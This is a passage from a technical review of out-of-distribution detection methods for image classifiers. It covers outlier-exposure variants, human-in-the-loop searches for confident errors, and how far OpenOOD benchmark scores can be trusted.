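DivOE improves on plain outlier exposure by 1.8 to 2.9 points. POEM did worse than outlier exposure on two of the three datasets and kept its advantage over greedy selection only on CIFAR-100. Having fewer outliers to choose from and less training time may both have hurt its results. Adding DivOE's alterations to POEM raised POEM's detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 84.8%.

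Altering every outlier in a batch could make detection worse than altering half of them. A very large $\epsilon$ brought the results back to those of plain outlier exposure. So the classifier still needs ordinary outliers as well as the hardest available ones.

### W-DOE: training against the worst nearby distribution

In *W-DOE*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) also train on a harder version of the given outliers, but they define "nearby" for whole distributions, again using the Wasserstein distance, and prove a guarantee. Here the distance is the smallest average change that turns one collection of images into another.

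Let $D_A$ be the distribution of the given outliers and $R(w; D)$ the average outlier exposure loss of a network with weights $w$ on a distribution $D$. The objective is the classification loss plus $\alpha$ times the worst regret within a radius $\rho$:

$$R_W(w;\rho) = R_{\text{familiar}}(w) + \alpha \sup_{D:\ \mathrm{WD}(D,\,D_A)\le\rho}\Big[R(w; D) - \inf_{w'} R(w'; D)\Big]$$

The regret is the part of the loss that better weights could remove. With the plain loss instead, training could get stuck on distributions that no network of this kind can handle.

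Searching over all distributions is impossible, so W-DOE changes the network's weights instead of the images. The reason this works is easiest to see in a single layer with weights $W$ and input $z$:

$$\big[W(I+\lambda A)\big]z = W\big[(I+\lambda A)z\big]$$

Changing the weights on the left has the same effect as changing the input on the right. In each training step, W-DOE searches for a weight change that raises an estimate of the regret, with a penalty for moving the outliers' features too far. It then reduces both the outlier loss of the altered network and the ordinary classification loss of the unaltered one. The search takes little compute because all outliers in a batch share the same weight change.

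The guarantee concerns the network $\hat w$ that minimises the objective on the training samples. If $D_O$ is the distribution of the real novel inputs, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{familiar}}(\hat w) + \alpha R(\hat w; D_O) \le \min_w R_W(w;\rho) + \alpha L \max\{\mathrm{WD}(D_O, D_A)-\rho,\,0\} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{\min\{m,n\}}} + \inf_w R(w; D_O)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of familiar images and outliers, $L$ limits how fast the losses can change, and $c$ depends on the complexity of the network and the accepted risk of failure. The distance term is zero if the real novel inputs lie within the radius. The theorem also holds when they lie outside it, but the bound gets worse in proportion to the excess distance. A developer can't check which case applies, because nobody can measure the distance to inputs that haven't been collected.

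Increasing the radius $\rho$ also increases the first term on the right, which Wang, Han and colleagues attribute mainly to the network's limited capacity. A more basic limit is that once the radius reaches the familiar data, the worst case includes the familiar distribution, and the objective requires both confident and uncertain predictions on the same images. This makes it hard to cover novel inputs that closely resemble the familiar ones.

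The bound is also on the average loss. Suppose the given outliers are all selfies, and the real novel inputs are 99% selfies and 1% shoes. The two distributions are close because they differ in only 1% of the images. The average loss can then be low even if the classifier confidently labels every shoe "pizza".

In practice, the link to the theorem is weak. The researchers replace the radius with a fixed penalty, estimate the regret from a gradient, and measure distance between features rather than between images. The value of $\rho$ for the trained network is therefore unknown.

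A simulation with points on a line shows the intended effect. The familiar points are centred at −2.5, the given outliers at 3.5 and the real novel points at 0.5, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. A boundary halfway between the familiar points and the given outliers falls at 0.5 and misses half the novel points. By the researchers' reasoning, a radius of 0.9 moves the boundary that far towards the familiar points, which would cut the misses to about 4%. There would be hardly any false alarms, because the familiar points end at about −1.

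On image data, W-DOE's gain over standard outlier exposure depends on the scoring. Wang, Han and colleagues report that W-DOE lowers FPR95 by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.3 on CIFAR-100. When they used the largest logit as the score for both methods and averaged five runs, W-DOE raised the detection rate from 94.0% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.8% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is still the largest of any method here over standard outlier exposure with the same score.

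Tests of the earlier version, DOE, gave mixed results. In Wang, Han and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100, DOE detected 73.5% of the novel images, almost 9 points more than outlier exposure. Zhu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on W-DOE, found that DOE detected 69.3% and outlier exposure 72.3%, although DOE had the higher AUROC. Adding DivOE's alterations raised DOE's detection rate to 79.7%.

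### When some of the outliers are familiar

All three methods assume that the outliers they start from are novel. Wang, Han and colleagues mixed familiar images into the outliers to test what happens when this is false. In the harder of their two settings, W-DOE detected 69% of the novel images and outlier exposure 59% when 10% of the mixture was familiar. When 50% was familiar, W-DOE detected 39% and outlier exposure 43%. Searching for the worst case can make detection worse here because the classifier is confident about familiar images, which gives them a high loss when they are labelled as outliers.

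Because outlier generators are trained on familiar images, they may produce a recognisable horse, and training on that image as an outlier teaches the classifier to be unsure about horses. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, call this "mistaken OOD generation". Their method, ATOL, builds a second, artificial detection task from generated images and links it to the real one, rather than trying to filter out the mistakes.

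1. Divide the generator's input space into two regions that don't overlap. One consists of small clusters, one for each familiar class, and the other is the space around them.
2. Train the generator so that points far apart in its input space produce images that are far apart too. Images from the clusters become artificial familiar data, labelled by cluster, and images from the surrounding space become artificial outliers.
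3. Train the classifier on the real and the artificial familiar images, and make it unsure about the artificial outliers.
4. At the same time, pull the features of each artificial familiar image towards those of real images with the same label.

The training objective adds up these parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}^{\text{real}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}^{\text{artificial}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{outliers}}^{\text{artificial}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

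An artificial "horse" doesn't have to look like a horse, as long as its features match those of real horses. If the artificial outliers' features differ from those of the artificial horses, they then also differ from those of real horses. This assumes that training succeeds at both matching and separating the features. If an artificial outlier is indistinguishable from a real horse, the classifier can't satisfy every term, and the original conflict remains.

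Separating the regions mattered most in the experiments. The full ATOL method detected 85.5% of novel images on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.7% without the alignment, 58.9% without the distance rule and 12.4% with overlapping regions. On CIFAR-100 it detected 44.8%, compared with 26.5% for Vernekar and colleagues' earlier generator and 23.3% for Lee and colleagues' adversarial one.

ATOL detected 79.2% on CIFAR-10 even with an untrained generator that had random weights. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the artificial task rather than from realistic outliers. Better generators did help, though, and with BigGAN, a large image generator, the detection rate on CIFAR-100 rose to 63.3%.

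### Diffusion and language models as sources of novelty

Newer methods take their outliers from models trained on much broader data than the classifier was. Most use a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which includes the method Dream-OOD, points out that an outlier near the boundary, unlike a familiar class, has no name to put in the prompt. Dream-OOD therefore samples new vectors in the space that the diffusion model uses for text and turns them into images. *BOOD* (2025) similarly replaces the class name's vector with a synthetic outlier feature.

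Small changes in such a vector can change the image unpredictably. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore steers the image itself. It starts with a prompt for a familiar class, such as a hen. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image, passes that estimate to the trained classifier, and adjusts the image to raise either its energy or its nearest-neighbour distance. Varying the step size gives outliers at different distances from the hen. Some of the resulting images keep the hen's overall shape but distort its comb, feathers or claws.

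Their tests used 100 ImageNet classes and four sets of novel images:

| Method | Detection rate at 95% | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score, no outliers | 51.3% | 0.895 |
| Dream-OOD | 61.2% | 0.920 |
| BOOD | 64.6% | 0.924 |
| NCIS | 66.1% | 0.933 |
| GOOD, energy score | 69.2% | 0.928 |
| GOOD, combined score | 82.3% | 0.963 |

Most of GOOD's lead comes from its new score, which combines energy and nearest-neighbour distance. With the energy score alone, its detection rate was only 3 points higher than that of NCIS, and its AUROC was slightly lower. The combined score weights its two parts by comparing the nearest-neighbour distances of the whole test set with those of held-out familiar images. A detector that judges inputs one at a time can't do this, and the right weight would change with the share of novel inputs.

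The outliers are limited to images the diffusion model can generate. Gao and colleagues found this limit with texture images, where NPOS, which generates features instead of images, did better.

Language models can be used to name things that are missing from the training data. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to list everything in a familiar photograph except its main subject. For a photograph of a panda, the list might include bamboo, a tourist and a railing. A diffusion model then repaints the photograph with these things in place of the panda, and the gradient of an energy-based loss adjusts the noise over three rounds. As printed, the adjustment lowers the energy, so it would favour pictures without a panda that the classifier still scores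 as familiar. Li and colleagues use the repainted images to fine-tune a detector based on CLIP, and report an AUROC 2.80% higher and an FPR95 11.13% lower than existing methods.

Background objects make good near-OOD examples but don't cover much else. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a similar bias when the language model proposes the outliers itself. When shown familiar images, the model proposed outliers very close to them, which helped with near-OOD inputs but failed with far-OOD ones. To avoid this, the model first proposes outliers from text alone. An image generator then draws them, and the model uses those pictures to refine its proposals.

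### What each method needs and where it stops

| Method | What it needs | What it searches | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEE-OoD | A few real outliers | Generated inputs with uncertain predictions | Inputs the classifier is confident about |
| POEM | A large, varied pool | Pool images near the estimated boundary | The contents of the pool |
| DivOE | Real outliers | Small pixel changes that raise confidence | A fixed distance from each outlier |
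| W-DOE | Real outliers | Weight changes that raise the regret | A penalty on moving the features |
| ATOL | A generator, no real outliers | The generator's input space outside the class clusters | The generator's range |
| GOOD | A diffusion model and a trained classifier | Images with high energy or unusual features | What the diffusion model can draw |
| *Vision Also You Need* | A multimodal language model and an image generator | Outliers proposed in words | What the language model proposes |

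A developer with only 16 photographs of bags could use SEE-OoD, DivOE or W-DOE, but not POEM, because there would be too few outliers to select from. It is unknown which of the three would work best, since none of the comparisons above includes SEE-OoD.

The methods also differ in how they treat confident errors. GOOD's energy guidance, like SEE-OoD's generator, moves towards inputs on which the classifier already has low confidence. DivOE searches for inputs that get a confident wrong answer. This is safe because it alters known outliers only slightly, and a slightly altered selfie is still not a dish. Farther from the known outliers, a picture that the classifier confidently labels "pizza" may be a shoe or an actual pizza, and the classifier's scores can't distinguish the two.

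## Finding confident errors with human labels

A person can usually see at a glance whether a picture the classifier labelled "pizza" shows a pizza or a shoe, so human labels can reveal errors that the classifier's scores can't. Human labelling takes time, so it matters which inputs a developer sends for labelling.

### Why the model's own score is not enough

Suppose the food classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a pizza probability of 0.96, but 100 of them show something else. A threshold on the MSP flags either all 1,000 or none. The probabilities imply 40 errors, and the true count of 100 can't be inferred from them. Labelling 50 photographs at random would turn up about five errors instead of the expected two, and show what kind they are, which helps in looking for the rest.

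*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device language model, found the same problem outside image classification. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and no easily computed signal from a single answer separated them. Comparing several answers to the same question helped, but that can't expose an error the model repeats every time.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Balachandran (2026) compares two situations in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Either the familiar data have drifted, so that odd-looking familiar inputs have become more common, or novel inputs have arrived that look exactly like those odd familiar ones. The unlabelled inputs are identical, so any rule that works without labels must treat both situations alike. If the rule keeps false alarms at 10% under drift,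 and 5% of inputs are novel in the other situation, it can detect at most 69% of the novel inputs.

### Guided exploration for unknown unknowns

The earliest searches for confident errors relied on people alone. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) describes a 2015 game, "Beat the Machine", which paid players to submit web pages that fooled a hate-speech classifier. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) then introduced the first algorithm for the task, which picks the inputs so people only have to label them.

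The algorithm needs each input's predicted class and confidence, but not the training data or access to the model's internals. The developer chooses one critical class $c$, for which wrong predictions have serious consequences, and the algorithm searches all inputs that the model assigned to this class with confidence above 0.65. In the paper's main example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours confidently labels a white dog "cat".

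Each query earns a reward:

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{true class} \neq c] - \gamma\,\mathrm{cost}(x)$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.2 and a cost of 1 for every image, finding an error earns 0.8 and labelling a correct prediction loses 0.2. For text, the cost rises with length.

The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can be used to distinguish those clusters from correct predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without informative features, no search could do better than a blind search.

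The algorithm first sorts the inputs into groups, each defined by a short rule, such as the presence of certain words or image patches. It favors rules whose members have similar features and confidence, and differ from the members of other groups. It adds rules one at a time, choosing the one that covers the most new inputs relative to its penalty. The researchers cite a guarantee for this greedy procedure, but the guarantee requires penalties that are never negative, and their formula can produce negative ones because it subtracts the distances to other groups.

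A bandit algorithm then decides which group to query next. After one query in each group, it always picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_t(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \sum_k N_t(k)}{N_t(i)}}$$

Here $\bar u_t(i)$ is the group's average reward so far and $N_t(i)$ is the number of queries in it, both weighted by age. The square root is a bonus for groups with few queries, and it serves the same purpose as the random draws in POEM's Thompson sampling. A queried input leaves its group, so early results become less informative about the inputs that remain. The weight of an old result is the number of inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left just after that query.

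Suppose the pet classifier has confidently labelled 44 photographs "cat", and the grouping step has produced a group of 4 that are mostly white dogs, a group of 20 that are mostly white cats, and a group of 20 that are mostly brown dogs. The budget is six queries. The first three, one per group, turn up a white dog, a white cat and a brown dog, with rewards of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8. The other three go as follows:

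| Query | Value, white dogs | Value, white cats | Value, brown dogs | Group chosen | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 2.28 | White dogs (tie) | A dog: error |
| 5 | 2.05 | 1.41 | 2.41 | Brown dogs | A brown cat: correct |
| 6 | 2.15 | 1.55 | 1.54 | White dogs | A dog: error |

The six queries find four errors, for a total reward of 2.8. By the sixth query, the white cats rank slightly above the brown dogs because the search has queried only one white cat, even though that one gave a bad result.

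Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with a different gap in the training data:

| Task | Gap in the training data | Critical class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film comments, positive or negative | Some groups of negative comments | Positive |
| Sentences, subjective or objective | Some groups of sentences | Objective |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | Book reviews (trained on electronics) | Positive |
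| Photographs, cat or dog | Black cats, and dogs of any other colour | Cat |

All the test inputs belong to known classes, so the experiments cover only unfamiliar-looking examples of those classes. The algorithm could also find inputs from a new class, since the only feedback it needs is whether the predicted class was right.

The researchers set a budget of 20% of the search space and measured regret, the reward lost compared with always querying the best group. Among algorithms given the same groups, their bandit had the lowest regret on three datasets, but on the product reviews a standard bandit that discounts old results at a fixed rate did slightly better. The complete method also had lower regret than querying at random, querying the least confident predictions, or querying the inputs farthest from the training data. The last of these is a simple form of novelty detection, and it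 had higher regret even though it used the training data.

### Errors beyond the expected number

A confidence of 0.65 is a low threshold for calling an error "confident". Maurer and Bennette point out that a model with accurate confidence is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes at that level. A search can therefore collect many errors without showing that the model is overconfident. They also repeat an objection by Bansal and Weld, who argued in 2018 that rewarding every error equally favors finding near copies of the same error.

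Bansal and Weld's reward favoured errors spread across the data. Maurer and Bennette found that querying the least confident predictions earned more of this reward on all four of their test datasets, because the reward also counted low-confidence errors near confident predictions. They proposed a reward of $\log(1/(1-c))$ for an error made with confidence $c$, minus a penalty for leaving parts of the data far from any discovered error. An error at confidence 0.65 earns 1.05, and one at 0.99 earns 4.61. In their experiments, a search with this reward found overconfident errors more reliably than the earlier methods did.

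*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) uses a simpler measure, the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the model's confidence. If 100 queried predictions have an average confidence of 0.9, about 10 should be wrong, so finding 30 errors gives a ratio of 3. A ratio near 1 would mean that the model's average confidence in the queried predictions was about right.

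### Learning from labelled deployment data

Finding errors doesn't by itself stop the model from repeating them. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a small number of labels to train both a better classifier and a detector. Its experiments simulate the unlabelled inputs a deployed system would receive. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 40% of these inputs are ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% show the same classes with added noise, and 10% are novel images, such as photographs of textures.

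To choose which inputs people should label, they look at how each input would change the classifier's weights:

1. Train the classifier on labelled familiar data and compute the average gradient of its loss, $\bar g$.
2. For each unlabelled input, treat the predicted class as correct, compute the gradient $g_i$, and subtract $\bar g$.
3. Find the single direction $v$ along which these differences are largest overall.
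4. Score each input by $\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$ and send the $k$ highest to people, who choose a known class or "none of these".

The classifier then trains on the original data plus the labelled noisy images. At the same time, a detector learns to separate the familiar data from the images that people labelled "none of these". The paper's theorem bounds the classifier's error on noisy images but doesn't cover the detector.

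These are the results with textures as the novel images:

| Labels | Selection | Accuracy on noisy images | Detection rate at 95% | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Energy score only | 75.1% | 47.2% | 0.852 |
| 100 | Closest to the boundary | 85.1% | 58.3% | 0.766 |
| 100 | Highest gradient score | 86.6% | 77.8% | 0.913 |
| 500 | Highest gradient score | 90.0% | 92.5% | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | Random | 89.2% | 90.6% | 0.954 |
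| 1,000 | Highest gradient score | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.983 |
| 2,000 | Highest gradient score | 91.1% | 96.4% | 0.989 |

With 100 labels, the choice of inputs mattered a lot. Labelling the inputs with the highest gradient scores yielded 43 textures, while labelling those closest to the boundary yielded only 6. With 1,000 labels, random selection came within 5 points of selecting by gradient score. Much of the benefit seems to come from simply having labelled examples of the right kind. The test textures came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would handle a kind of image that nobody had labelled.

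The gradient score also tends to be low for confident errors. The gradient of the classification loss is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, which here is the classifier's own prediction. For a selfie with a uniform prediction, the difference is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). For one with a pizza probability of 0.97, it is (−0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), which is 25 times smaller. If the two selfies are otherwise alike and $\bar g$ is negligible, the confident error has a score 625 times lower. Unlike random selection, Bai and colleagues' selection therefore favours inputs the classifier is already unsure about, and catching confident errors depends on how well the detector generalises from those.

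### ASAT: a limit on false acceptances

The usual threshold rule fixes the share of familiar inputs that pass but doesn't control the share of novel inputs that pass. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) instead lets the developer set a limit $\alpha$ on the false acceptance rate, which is the share of novel inputs that the detector lets through. The system is designed to accept as many familiar inputs as possible within that limit. ASAT stands for "adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold", because the scoring and the threshold both change during use.

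A person labels every input that the detector flags and a random sample of those it accepts, each chosen with probability $p$, usually 0.2. Each novel input found in the sample counts as $1/p$ novel inputs, to account for the accepted inputs that nobody checked. Suppose $p = 0.2$ and people find 90 novel inputs among the flagged ones and 2 in the sample. The 2 count as 10, so the detector accepted an estimated 10 of 100 novel inputs, a false acceptance rate of 10%.

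The same labels can be reused to estimate the rate for any score $S$ and threshold $\lambda$:

$$\hat F_t(S,\lambda) = \frac{\sum_u Z_u\,\mathbb{1}[S(x_u) < \lambda]}{\sum_u Z_u}$$

The sum runs over the labelled novel inputs, and $Z_u$ is 1 for a flagged input and $1/p$ for one found in a random check. ASAT picks the most permissive threshold for which $\hat F_t + \psi_t \le \alpha$, where the safety margin $\psi_t$ shrinks as novel examples accumulate. After enough additional novel examples arrive, ASAT also trains a small network on the classifier's features to produce a new score. It adopts this score only if the score would accept clearly more of the familiar inputs.

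Yamada and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the false acceptance rate stays below $\alpha$ at all times once the system has enough data. The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently from distributions that don't change and that the human labels are correct. It also applies only to a stricter version of ASAT, which sets the threshold for each score using labels collected after that score was trained, because reusing the training examples could make the score look better than it is. In their experiments, the researchers did reuse those examples, and they replaced the proven margin with a smaller, tuned one, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

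The proven margin requires far more labels than the tuned one. For a limit of 5% and a 5% risk of failure, the proven formula requires more than 16,000 labelled novel inputs before the system may accept anything, which means labelling over 80,000 inputs if 20% are novel. With the tuned margin and the same share of novel inputs, a simulation began accepting after about 2,500 inputs, of which about 500 were novel. When only 5% were novel, it took about 10,000 inputs to collect about 500 novel ones. When 20% were novel but the limit was lowered to 1%, the simulation began accepting after about 66,000 inputs.

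In the main simulation, people labelled about 46,000 of 100,000 inputs. The system accepted 4.2% of novel inputs and 87.4% of familiar ones, close to the best possible 89.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ASAT also kept the share of novel inputs it accepted below the 5% limit while the novel data stayed the same.

To test how ASAT handles change, the researchers switched to different novel images after 50,000 inputs. Switching from easy novel images to hard ones pushed the false acceptance rate above the 5% limit until the system had collected enough new labels, while the opposite switch did not break the limit. When the novel images changed from scenes to CIFAR-100 objects, ASAT at first did worse than a version with a fixed score, because its score had specialised in scenes. It then recovered and accepted more familiar images than that version. Using only recent labels sped up the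 recovery, but the smaller sample needed a wider safety margin, so ASAT accepted fewer familiar images.

Even without a change, the limit applies only to novel inputs as a whole, so a detector can meet it while accepting every example of a rare kind. The same is true of W-DOE's bound on the average loss.

### Costs and blind spots

Few organisations can label almost half of their inputs. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a labelling budget of 5% on four collections of medical images, with the datasets' own labels standing in for physicians. The system requests labels for images that it would only just accept. It stores the features of the labelled images and adjusts the scores of later images that resemble them, without retraining. The average detection rate at 95% rose from 27.4% to 39.7%. With the model's own guesses in place of these labels, the rate reached only 29.6%.

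Having labels mattered more than how the images were chosen. With the same adjustment but randomly chosen images, the average detection rate was 37.5%, and on one of the four collections random choice did better, at 82.1% against 77.6%. Labeling more images added little, because images from the same narrow range of scores became redundant. The detector still missed about 60% of the novel images, and a search near the threshold is unlikely to request labels for those the detector confidently accepts.

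People also make mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating only 77% of the time. Judging teaching is subjective, so reviewers may do better on tasks such as recognising a shoe. Mistakes do the most harm when reviewers overlook the same inputs as the model. In the ASAT example above, if reviewers mistook half of the accepted novel inputs for familiar ones, the estimated false acceptance rate would fall from 10% to about 5%. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several people about each input, which helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Yamada and colleagues suggest statistical corrections. Neither group tested its suggestion.

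Finding rare errors takes many queries. If one input in 1,000 shows a certain kind of error, about 3,000 random queries give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A guided search can do better only if its groups happen to isolate that kind of error or if it has already found an example.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address the related question of when to stop looking. They calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next output will show a kind of failure not seen before. The bound holds even if the developer checks it after every label and stops as soon as it is low enough. On records of coding agents that they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure, they needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to bring the bound below 10%.

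Combining an automatic labeller with occasional checks against the true labels reduced the number of checked sessions to 896, but the test then had to run through 8,943 sessions. Another way of combining them needed 3,297 checks, so it did not reduce the number of checks. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can rule out an extremely rare and extremely harmful failure.

Errors are hardest to find when the classifier's features don't reveal them. ASAT and CHILD both use the classifier's features. If the classifier gives a shoe nearly the same features as a pizza, which can happen, a score built on those features will be nearly the same for both, however many shoes people label. Lakkaraju and colleagues' grouping can use features unrelated to the classifier, so it may separate inputs that the classifier confuses, if those other features capture the difference. Random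 queries don't depend on features, but using them to find an error that appears once in 1,000 inputs takes thousands of labels.

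## Benchmarks and how far their scores can be trusted

Labelling thousands of inputs to find a few errors is slow, so researchers mostly compare detectors on image collections that already have labels. A benchmark fixes the familiar dataset, several novel datasets, the classifiers and the measures, which makes scores comparable. But a detector with a high score may still do badly on novel inputs that the benchmark doesn't include.

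### How OpenOOD is built

*OpenOOD v1.5* charts the test conditions of more than 100 papers and finds no consistent choice of datasets. Some papers used resized images with visible artefacts, which a detector can pick out without recognising anything new. The OpenOOD researchers responded with a shared benchmark. They released version 1.5 in June 2023, along with a public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). It has four standard settings:

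| Familiar dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Outliers for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None |

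ImageNet-1K is the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a much larger ImageNet collection. NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images.

The classifiers are fixed too. For the three smaller settings, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 (a small standard image network) three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used a public ResNet-50. Detectors with adjustable settings get a separate validation set of novel images from classes that do not appear in the test.

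"Near" and "far" are defined differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, the researchers sorted the novel datasets by content, with objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The paper finds that near-OOD detection remains harder than far-OOD detection, but on ImageNet this follows from how the datasets were sorted.

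### What the comparison of 40 methods found

No method led everywhere. These are AUROC figures for some of the nearly 40 methods, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it. (The benchmark's FPR95 is the version that counts false alarms.)

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
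| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| VOS | 0.877 / 0.908 | 0.809 / 0.813 | 0.825 / 0.910 | not tested |
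| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.848 / 0.890 | not tested |

ASH deletes most of an input's feature values, rescales the rest and then computes the energy. It did best among the methods in this table on ImageNet-1K and worst on CIFAR-10. It also did much worse when the ResNet was replaced with a transformer, a different type of network. Training the classifier on more varied versions of its own images helped. One such scheme, AugMix, raised ASH's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822.

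Training with outliers had mixed results. Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score in all three settings where the researchers tested it. But on far-OOD images, nearest-neighbour distance beat it in the CIFAR-100 setting without using any outliers, and even plain MSP beat it in the ImageNet-200 setting. *OpenOOD v1.5* attributes the near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the training outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. The outlier and test classes don't overlap, but both sets consist of ImageNet photographs.

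Training on real outliers was not enough by itself, either. Two of the three other methods tested that do this did worse than the MSP on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images. VOS, which trains on synthetic features, stayed within 0.016 of the plain energy score throughout.

The full-spectrum setting adds corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs of known classes to the familiar test images. Most detectors lost more than 0.10 of their near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K because they treated an unusual style as a new class. The MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608. But the classifier's accuracy also dropped, from 76% on the ordinary familiar images to 54% on the mixed set. Some of the alarms counted as false would therefore have prevented a wrong answer, and an operator who cares mainly about errors might welcome them.

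### Leading results in 2026

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a new score called FOLD on the same four settings in June 2026. FOLD shortens the feature vector, recomputes the class probabilities $p_i$, and measures how sharply the energy curves at that point. Because the last layer of the classifier is linear, the curvature works out to

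$$S_{\text{FOLD}}(x) = \sum_i p_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_i p_i w_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $w_i$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $i$. This is the spread of the weight vectors, each counted in proportion to its probability. It is large when several quite different classes share the probability, and zero when one class has all of it. Shortening the features keeps very long feature vectors from driving the probabilities to 0 and 1, where the score would vanish.

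The table gives the best average AUROC in that comparison, which covers only detection scores applied to already trained classifiers. The last column gives the average AUROC for outlier exposure, computed from the *OpenOOD v1.5* results.

| Familiar dataset | Best score, June 2026 | AUROC | Outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 | FOLD with ReAct | 0.822 | 0.837 |
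| ImageNet-200 | FOLD with ASH | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| ImageNet-1K | ASH | 0.887 | not tested |

ReAct, like ASH, alters the features before scoring; it caps unusually large values. FOLD with ReAct averaged 0.879 over all four settings, compared with 0.863 for the best earlier score. Much of that lead depends on how far FOLD shortens the features. When Park and colleagues chose the amount of shortening using only familiar images, FOLD's best average was 0.862, the same as for the nearest-neighbour distance.

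Their comparison leaves out SCALE, a close relative of ASH. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) reports AUROCs for SCALE of 0.774 on SSB-hard and 0.854 on NINCO with the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, compared with 0.721 and 0.800 for the MSP. SCALE's average of 0.814 is slightly below the 0.822 that ASH reached with AugMix in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The leading near-OOD scores for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K have hardly changed since 2023.

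### Known classes among the novel images

A benchmark score is meaningful only if the images it treats as novel really are novel. The 2023 NINCO study found objects from ImageNet classes in popular test sets that were meant to be novel to ImageNet detectors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that in some of these sets, more than half of the images showed such objects.

If half of 1,000 "novel" test images actually show known classes, a perfect detector at the usual threshold flags the 500 novel images and about 25 of the others, so its measured detection rate is 52.5%. Its AUROC is 0.75, because it does no better than chance on the mislabelled half. A worse detector that reacts to unusual lighting or backgrounds might flag more of the mislabelled images and score higher.

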